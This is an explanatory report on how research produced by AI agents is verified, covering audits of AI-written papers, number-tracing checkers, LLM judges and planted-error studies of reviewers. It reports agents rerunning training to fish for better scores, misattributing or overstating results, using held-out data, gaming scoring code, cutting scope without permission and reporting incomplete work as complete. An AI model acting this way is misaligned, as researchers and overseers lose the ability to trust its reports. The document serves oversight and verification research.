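# Verifying Research Produced by AI Systems

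## What has to be checked when AI systems do research

Verifying a research result means checking, without relying on the researcher's word, whether the result is true and whether the work was done as the write-up describes. In scientific publishing, authors check their own work first, and then reviewers and other laboratories check it. Software has now begun to take the author's place. An AI research agent is a language model (a program that produces text and computer code) with tools for tasks such as searching the literature and running experiments. It carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, counts a system as a research agent only if the system, not a person, selects the next action within a stage. This excludes a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time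 under a scientist's direction. An automated alignment researcher is an AI research agent that looks for methods to make other models behave as their developers intend.

### From question to paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, writes code to test them, runs the experiments, plots and analyses the data, writes the manuscript and then reviews its own paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

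*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) went further and let an off-the-shelf coding agent choose the question. The agent looked for problems in other fields that a recent technology might address, screened the candidates for known ways of failing, and got a critique from a different model. After the agent ran the study, a reviewer from another model family reran the work from its records, and the agent revised the paper. All five runs were done on a laptop and produced a finished paper with no research input from people.

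In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents only a short statement of scope, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make real progress and not stop. Within weeks the agents had filled a large archive with notes, draft papers and machine-checkable proofs on five topics in optimization and the physical sciences. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend over a quarter of the saved time checking what it produced. They point out that when one person can produce more than they can read, the work lacks the author's own first review, which no number of later reviews can replace.

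Agents already do much of the daily work inside the companies that build language models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI estimates that in October agents there finished, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Researchers may have changed what they delegate over those months, so the rise does not measure capability alone. According to Anthropic's index, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under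 1% in February, where "led" means completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

Some of this measurement already relies on AI judgement. OpenAI's September figures used an AI classifier to determine which tasks counted as successes, and Anthropic's index used some ratings from Claude.

OpenAI says it is building an automated researcher partly in the hope of solving alignment. Errors in alignment research may do more harm than errors in most fields, because a company that wrongly believes a safety method works may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

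### Four questions about a result

A reader can ask four separate questions about any result. Did the researchers do the work they describe? Does repeating the work give the same result? Does the result hold with new data? Does it mean what the researchers say it means?

The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing that worked. It reran near-identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a better score, and in its transcript it described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the metrics.

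A sceptical reader who loads the saved checkpoint and scores it again should get the reported number, so the result looks fine on the second question. Training the model from scratch would probably give a lower number. A reader would have to compare the logs with the write-up to learn how the agent got the score. The claim that the new method caused the improvement would be false in any case.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest collection of cases, from an experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents' audits recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. However, an agent acting as journal editor read the code of three submissions and found a gap between code and claim in each. One script overwrote failed attempts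 with the correct answer. An integrity check of this kind tests whether a paper truthfully reports the work done, so a dull or badly designed study can still pass.

Another agent in the same experiment found that benchmark answers had leaked into its study. Accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it, and the lower figure was not statistically significant. Rerunning the original files would have given 91.7% again.

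Interpretation of results was the weakest point. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. At one point, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (a server's refusals to accept more requests) as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Repeating the analysis would not reveal this mistake, because the same log files would produce the same plot.

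### Reproduction, robustness and replication

A reproduction repeats a study's analysis or experiment on the same data, using either the original code or the paper's description. A robustness test applies other reasonable analyses to the same data to answer the same question. A replication tests the same claim with new data.

Suppose a paper reports that a training method makes a model lie less often on 500 test questions. A second team could reproduce the result by running the paper's code on the same questions, or by writing its own code from the paper's description. It could test robustness by scoring the model's original answers under another sensible definition of lying. It could replicate the finding by writing 500 new questions and repeating the experiment on them. If the original questions happened to suit the method, the reproduction and the robustness test could both succeed while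 the replication failed.

Rerunning the original code to reproduce a result also repeats any bugs in it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that generated code may run without error while implementing the wrong algorithm. Writing new code from the description may reveal such an error. Rerunning the original training code with a new random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) still counts as a reproduction under these definitions, though it tests more than recomputing a table does.

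Social scientists distinguish between reproducibility, robustness and replicability. SCORE, a large Center for Open Science (COS) project on the credibility of social and behavioural research, produced a separate paper on each. Machine learning researchers use the terms more loosely. *AI for Auto-Research* describes PaperBench, a benchmark on which agents try to rebuild published results, as a test of "replication" and of "reproducing" in the same sentence. A reader who sees "we replicated the result" in a machine learning paper therefore has to check whether the data were new.

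### What current systems let a reader check

None of these checks is possible unless the producers of a result release enough material. Ding and colleagues searched for work on research agents published between 2023 and June 2026, kept 35 of 125 candidates, and read 26 in full, of which 24 described a system that runs. Twenty of those 24 (83%) released their code, but only nine (38%) released the random seeds or execution traces (step-by-step logs of what the system did) that a reader needs to repeat a particular run. Sixteen disclosed how they had selected the results they reported. In the other eight, a reader cannot tell whether the paper shows a typical run or the best of many. Only nine reported any method for checking that a finding was new.

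Ding and colleagues also found nine "closed-loop" systems, in which results feed back into the choice of the next step. Seven used an internal score or metric to drive the loop, and the released material for another did not show how the feedback worked. The ninth, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment.

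The sample is so small that coding three systems differently would change any of these percentages by more than ten points. One person did the main coding. A second person coded ten of the systems from their abstracts alone, and agreed with the first 90% of the time about released materials but only 50% of the time about how autonomous a system was. The figures for code and seeds are therefore more reliable than those for autonomy. They may still make the field look better than it is, because the survey team didn't test whether the released code runs.

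### A ranking of checks

Ding and colleagues sort checks into eight tiers by soundness (whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right).

| Tier | Check | Typical use | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement matches the intended claim |
| II | Executable test | Coding agents | Inputs outside the test; right number, wrong mechanism |
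| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Robotic laboratories | What the measurement means |
| IV | Citation of sources | Literature reviews | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
| V | Proxy score or learned verifier | Loops driven by an internal metric | Whether the agent gamed the score |
| VI | Human expert | Joint work by people and AI | Whether the output misled the expert |
| VII | Agreement among agents, logs | Multi-agent systems | Errors the agents have in common |
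| VIII | A model's own opinion | LLM judges | Nearly everything |

The top tier of verification is the proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. The lowest tier is the LLM judge, a language model that grades work against written criteria. LLM judges agree only roughly with people, and they tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and text they wrote themselves. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) reports that a system's papers earned higher average ratings than papers by human authors, but this comparison belongs in the lowest tier because the raters were AI review agents.

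Different claims from the same system can belong to different tiers. If a program fits an equation to data, there is a tier II check on how well the equation predicts held-out measurements, but no check on whether it is the true physical law. According to the survey, a recurring failure in the literature is treating evidence for the well-checked claim as if it also supported the unchecked one.

The order of the middle tiers is debatable. The survey ranks learned verifiers above human experts, even though it describes these verifiers as models that an agent can game, and an expert who reruns the code is already doing a tier II check. More importantly for anyone deciding what to trust, the ranking doesn't estimate how many false claims get through.

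### What a single check buys

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. Its catch rate is the share of false or faulty claims that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it flags. Both are needed, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also flags every sound claim.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims from AI research agents, 300 are false, and a check flags 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

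| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| True claims | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| All claims | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 750 claims that pass, 120 (16%) are false. Before the check, 30% of all claims were false, so the check cuts a reader's risk of picking a false claim at random by nearly half. But it also flags 70 true claims, more than a quarter of everything flagged, and these are lost unless someone re-examines them.

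In general, if *f* is the share of claims that are false at the start, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false alarm rate, the share of false claims among those that pass is

*f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)].

The same calculation is easier to think about in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is false by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *a*), which here is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, whatever the starting odds. If 600 of the 1,000 claims had been false, 240 of the 600 that passed would be false, or 40%. If only 100 had been false, less than 5% of those that passed would be false. A reader who doesn't know how often that kind of agent is wrong therefore learns little from being told that a claim passed review.

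A single catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors a check finds. A check that catches every copying mistake but never detects a leaked test set might score 60% on some mixture of the two, and a second check that missed the same errors would add nothing. If an agent revises its work until it passes the check, the remaining errors will be ones the check cannot find, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes will overstate how well the check works on the revised version.

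## Audits of papers written by AI agents

An audit of an AI-written paper compares its text with the agent's code, logs and result files. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) carried out such an audit in *Into the Unknown*, using research questions that nobody had yet answered. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or past posts at US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to their own papers. Each study had to be unpublished, possible to carry out in code alone, and worth publishing if done well. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

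Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, a description of the new study, and the conditions the grader would apply. The agents had internet access, computing hardware chosen in consultation with the scientists, and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the researchers relaunched it up to five times, until it judged its submission complete.

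A paper had to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper truthfully reports the work, so that its numbers trace to the logs and its method matches the code.
- **Completeness:** the submission includes the required files and records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation and a training log for each random seed.
- **Sufficiency:** the results and analysis meet the standard that the scientist set in advance.

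An AI model drafted these conditions as a list of narrow questions, and the scientists corrected the drafts. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then graded every submission four times. A paper met a condition only if it passed every question under that condition in at least three of the four gradings.

No paper met all three conditions. On integrity, 114 of the 135 failed. Only one paper was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard.

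| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Papers (of 15) passing every integrity question | Papers passing at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
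| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the headline figure look worse than the underlying work, but it explains only a small part of the result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) re-analysed all 540 released gradings and counted 2,376 integrity questions, or about 18 per paper. An agent that passed each question 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 18 in only about 40% of its papers. However, 104 of the 135 papers also fail the looser 90% standard. The rates may become outdated quickly, since Claude Opus 5 had no papers that passed and Opus 5.5 had four.

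### Text that does not match the code

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not done. Many papers failed in several ways. Only two presented hard-coded values as if the program had computed them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same pattern in the individual questions. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether code and text agreed and 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those about hard-coded values. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that overt cheating, including leakage of test data, was very rare. Lee and colleagues'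 category counts are less reassuring about leakage, since 23 papers, about one in six, used held-out data during development.

A Google team found similar mismatches in another set of papers. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, had five research systems write three papers each on five optimisation problems from computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. All five systems ran on the same language model. The team then applied four checks to the 75 papers:

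1. **Score:** rerun the submitted program on the benchmark's own scoring code and compare the result with the paper's headline score, allowing for random variation between runs.
2. **Task rules:** ask LLM judges whether the program breaks the rules, for example by exploiting a gap in the scoring code. A majority of five judgements decides.
3. **References:** look up every entry in the bibliography in academic databases.
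4. **Method:** ask LLM judges to compare the method section with the program. Leaving out details is acceptable, but describing a fundamentally different algorithm is not.

| System | Score reproduced | Broke task rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
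| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because scores on one problem depend on machine speed. AI Scientist-v2, a successor to The AI Scientist, was a poor fit for the benchmark, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its results on task rules and method with those of the other systems. Among the other three existing systems, 25 of 45 papers failed the method check.

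One AutoResearchClaw paper failed the method check even though its reported score was within 3% of the rerun's score. The paper described a scheduler that used a low-compute estimate in place of a full simulation, but the submitted program ran the full simulation at every step.

How often each system invented references depended on how it found its sources. DeepScientist had search tools and instructions to use them, but its logs from all 15 papers contain no searches, and 21% of its references did not exist. The three invented references that the audit counted against AutoResearchClaw all cited the same real paper under the wrong title, copied from a list that came with the software. The check covers only whether a source exists, so a real source that doesn't support the claim still passes.

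### Numbers from the wrong run

A misattributed number is a reported value that exists in the records but comes from a different run, metric or experiment than the one stated in the paper. In the Google audit, one AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79. The higher score belonged to a different program that the system had tried during its search.

To find out how common this is, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand, drawn from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The other 211 divided as follows:

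| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| In the files, but only for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files. Correcting for how the team chose its sample lowers the share to 81%. In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another, it credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline (the existing method used for comparison). The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented either, since an agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it.

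Checking a reported value by searching for it in the files fails on misattributed numbers, because they are in the files. In the labelled sample, this check caught only 3 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or about 6%. The files also contain so many numbers that wrong values match by accident. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

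These accidental matches weaken the conclusion that agents misattribute numbers rather than invent them. If an agent invented a number of plausible size, it would probably match an unrelated value, and the labelling rules would count it as misattributed. One reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a timing line that read 1.57 seconds. Chance matches alone could produce a share of misattributed numbers close to the one observed. Cases like the baseline's 0.9992 are better evidence of misattribution, because the matching entry measures the same quantity in a closely related run.

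### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model.

1. **Collect the claims.** The checker extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It stores the words around each number or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
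2. **Collect the evidence.** It reads every number in the result files and logs, along with the labels attached to it. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number written there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. **Match the values.** It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number, and sets aside bulk data such as long lists.
4. **Score the context.** It measures how many words the claim and each matching entry share, and keeps the best score.
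5. **Try decoys.** It repeats the search with up to ten nearby wrong numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. **Decide.** It certifies the number if the context score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set of words attached to the entry, the context score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

Suppose a claim has eight context words, an entry has six, and they share four. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 4/(√10 × √8), or about 0.45. An entry with a long list of generic labels scores lower because the extra words enlarge the denominator.

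In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number. The match had a context score of 0.38, which no decoy equalled. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result. A human also labelled this number "wrong source".

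The context score and the decoys protect against different errors. The context score alone gave the same precision (the share of certified numbers that are traceable) as the full checker, but it would have certified 19% of deliberately wrong values. Adding the decoys cut this to 1.3%, but also meant that fewer sound numbers were certified.

The full checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92%. The team had fixed the rules before labelling any numbers. On papers that it had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. But the checker certifies only about 23% of all reported results. (The share in the labelled sample is higher because the team deliberately included more certified numbers.)

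A number that the checker leaves uncertified is often correct. If a reader treated every uncertified number in the sample as false, they would catch 87% of the false numbers (46 of 53), but the false alarm rate would be 51% (80 of 158), and about 65% in the papers as a whole. The checker is therefore useful for deciding which numbers a person can skip, but much less useful for accusing an agent of misreporting.

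Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted more of the unsupported ones (19 of 53, against the checker's seven). Among the numbers that the team had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable.

Both annotators who produced the labels belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after one revised four labels to fit the written rules. Like other integrity checks, the checker can't assess the quality of an experiment.

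### How much the judge matters

GPT-6-Astra, which was also the best-performing agent, assigned the 114 integrity failures. To test how much the choice of grader mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and questions. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two models disagreed on eight papers, seven of which Opus 5.5 passed.

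Both judges rated papers by OpenAI's agents most trustworthy, followed by papers by Anthropic's agents and then by open-weight agents. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to the files, so the gap between them is not purely a difference between models.

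Some of the gap may be noise. In an earlier test by Lee and colleagues, each model graded the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 did so for 69%. In the later comparison, Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. Nobody checked which judge was right on the disputed questions, so the comparison shows that the pass rate is uncertain but not whether it is too high or too low.

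Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-6-Astra with the scientists, who each read three anonymised AI-written papers. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. The questions covered 75% of their criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the judge's verdicts matched 64% of those. The scientists read papers rather than logs, so this match is little evidence that the integrity verdicts are right.

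The checker certified 14% of the numbers in papers by Claude Opus 5.5, against 63% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The judge, GPT-6-Astra, had given the two agents similar integrity scores, but only two or three of its questions per paper were about tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly and the rest less carefully, but they haven't labelled enough of its numbers to confirm this.

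LLM judges also missed cheating in the Google audit. On one problem, which rewards arranging a table so that a language model can reuse earlier work, programs from three systems moved values between columns to inflate the score. The scoring code counted rows and characters but didn't check whether values stayed in their columns. A majority of judges caught this in AI-Researcher's program. Only two of five flagged it in DeepScientist's program and one of five in ScientistOne's, so the audit's results table shows no violations for either system. People reviewed everything that the score, rules and reference checks flagged, but nobody searched systematically for what the checks had missed, so the true failure rates are probably higher than reported.

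### Checking during the work

Agents were poor judges of their own papers. Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent checked its own work leniently, accepting a narrow test as proof that it had met a broad requirement or ignoring evidence against its result. In 34 runs the agent noticed an unmet requirement and reported it as a limitation instead of fixing it. In 21 runs it reduced the scope of the study without permission.

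Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of model at two sizes but scheduled them at only one size. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but based it on the incomplete schedule rather than the original plan. The program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this program in later reviews.

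Meng and colleagues designed ScientistOne to prevent such errors by recording evidence before writing. Under their rule, Chain-of-Evidence, every claim must trace through recorded steps to a source. The system takes its references from a scholarly database and reads the papers in full. It drafts an outline in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, score file, reference or follow-up experiment. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the headline score is correct, and a language model looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims. The system then revises the outline, turns it into a paper, and checks the finished sentences against their tags.

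ScientistOne had the best results in the audit, and 627 of its 639 numerical claims matched the log lines their tags pointed to. But this check mainly compares values, so a number tagged to the wrong run would still match its tag. The check could therefore miss the misattribution that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found to be common. One ScientistOne paper also described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the submitted program never called a language model. All these checks assume that the logs have not been falsified, which is one reason for the signed records discussed later.

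It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the evidence links, because the Google team designed the rule, the audit and the winning system, and compared ScientistOne with other systems rather than with a version without the links. The evidence is strongest for references. The two systems that stored database results before writing, ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2, invented none, while the two that relied on the model's memory invented 9% and 21% of their references.

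More searching also led to more cheating. On the table problem, ScientistOne normally scored up to four versions of each candidate program, and almost none of the candidates gamed the metric. When it scored up to 20 versions of each, about 70% of the candidates gamed it.

### Competent engineering, rejected science

Integrity checks do not show whether an agent can answer a research question well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent was given the central question of an unpublished conference submission and the researchers who wrote the submission graded the agent's paper. Because the original work was not public, the agent could not look up the answer. The study is part of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*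 (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) started this project to study agents on long, realistic tasks through close reading of a few cases.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted two research questions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that predicts values in tables no longer resemble its training data. The agent reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

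The reviewers objected mainly to the agent's choice of experiments and its reasoning. The agent had tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the study of tables, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Within 14 hours, the agent had considered and rejected six approaches, and it finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

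Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its results look better. In *Into the Unknown*, all 15 papers by the same model failed on integrity, but the judge there also failed papers for smaller mismatches, while the CRUX team was looking for deception. The CRUX agent was also told to double-check its helper agents' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the final paper.

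AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. But the reviews don't show that AI can recognise good research, because neither paper was good.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When the team repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, that agent also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution, which suggests the failure was not specific to one model.

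## Planted errors: how many reviewers and AI checkers find

Nobody knows how many errors the AI-written papers in the last section contained, so the share that the audits found is also unknown. To measure a catch rate directly, researchers have to plant errors themselves. They alter a paper or a list of claims in known places, give it to a reviewer who doesn't know where those places are, and count how many of the planted errors the reviewer reports.

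A false alarm rate takes more work to measure. Researchers can also give the reviewer an unaltered copy, but real papers have errors of their own, so someone has to judge whether each complaint about that copy is right. Two of the AI benchmarks below omit this step.

### Human reviewers

Medical journals tested human reviewers with planted errors in the 1990s and 2000s. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a control group or one of two kinds of training. The reviewers read papers to which the team had added nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, or about 30%. Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported a similarly low count in 1998. Their 221 reviewers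 commented on an average of two weaknesses in an altered paper. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports affected the count.

In the *BMJ* trial, both groups of trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to a summary from ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied widely between trials.

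Editors seem to know which reviewers are careful. In a study by Callaham and colleagues, reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those they rated poorly. How often reviewers recommended acceptance poorly predicted how many flaws they found.

Later studies turned to teaching and checklists. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* trained junior doctors on five manuscripts, each with ten deliberate errors. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* looked at naturally occurring gaps in 120 reports of clinical trials. It found that early-career reviewers with an online checklist spotted these gaps more accurately than the journals' usual process did.

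### Checking claims against an agent's records

A journal reviewer usually sees only the paper, but an AI research agent can also leave a record of every step. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much such records help an auditor. Their system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves its full state after each task, organizes the results by round of research and keeps every version of its code. They had DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent each build a program that classifies variable stars.

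The experiment then went as follows:

1. The team took 50 claims from each system's final report.
2. They corrupted 25 of the claims to make the results look better, for example by raising a score, deleting a caveat or describing a validation test that the agent had never run. They did this five times, with a different random selection each time.
3. A language model acting as auditor read the claims and the system's records, and labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as catching a corrupted claim.

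Queen and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. If the auditor flags *T* of the 25 corrupted claims and *F* of the 25 sound ones,

F1 = 2*T* / (*T* + *F* + 25).

GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records, which implies a catch rate of at least about 93% and a false alarm rate of at most about 7%. GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna came close. All three scored lower on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, and Terra's and Luna's scores fell more than Sol's.

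Without any records, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the coding agent's. Flagging every claim would score 0.67, so GPT-5.6-Sol must have flagged very few. On average, it can have caught only about two to nine of the 25 corrupted claims.

Audits sometimes missed errors when the evidence was in the record but hard to find. One planted error changed the share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits of Kosmos caught it, because the relevant summary just pointed to another file that held the true value. The altered version of the coding agent's report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three audits missed this, although the evidence was available across separate experiments.

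The three systems made different claims, so some of the gap between them could be due to corruptions that were easier to spot. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after the team adjusted for difficulty, as rated by other language models. However, its designers ran the comparison, and it covered only one research task.

The corrupted lists also contained far more false claims than a reader would expect in an ordinary report. If an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones, 96% of its flags would be correct when half the claims are false, but only about 56% would be correct when one claim in twenty is false.

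More importantly, every corrupted claim contradicted the records, so the experiment didn't test whether an auditor notices a bad analysis. An auditor can find such problems if asked to examine the method. In a genetics project, an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. Another audit traced a protein model's predictions to test data that the agent had downloaded against instructions. There is no way to know how many other errors the audits missed.

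Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an AI-written paper with 36 planted errors and an hour to review it. Four had the paper and the code but no AI tools, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the agent's records and an AI auditor to question, and found an average of 3.5. The difference is large for such a small group, but the comparison is partly between having AI help and having none. Even the better group found fewer than one in ten of the errors on average. These reviewers had to work out for themselves what to check, while the automated auditor had received a list of 50 claims to label one by one.

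### Reviewing the paper alone

Most AI reviewers get only the paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics, and general problems such as a method that doesn't match the results) and three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a value whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the text, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers. The table shows the share of planted errors that seven of them caught in the astrophysics papers.

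| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 51.1% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
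| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Skepthical is the team's own system. It combines models from three companies with computer algebra, executed code and copies of the cited papers. OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, and it did hardly better on machine learning, the field it was trained for (1.7%). Systems that offer "AI review" therefore range from those that check a paper fairly thoroughly to those that barely check it.

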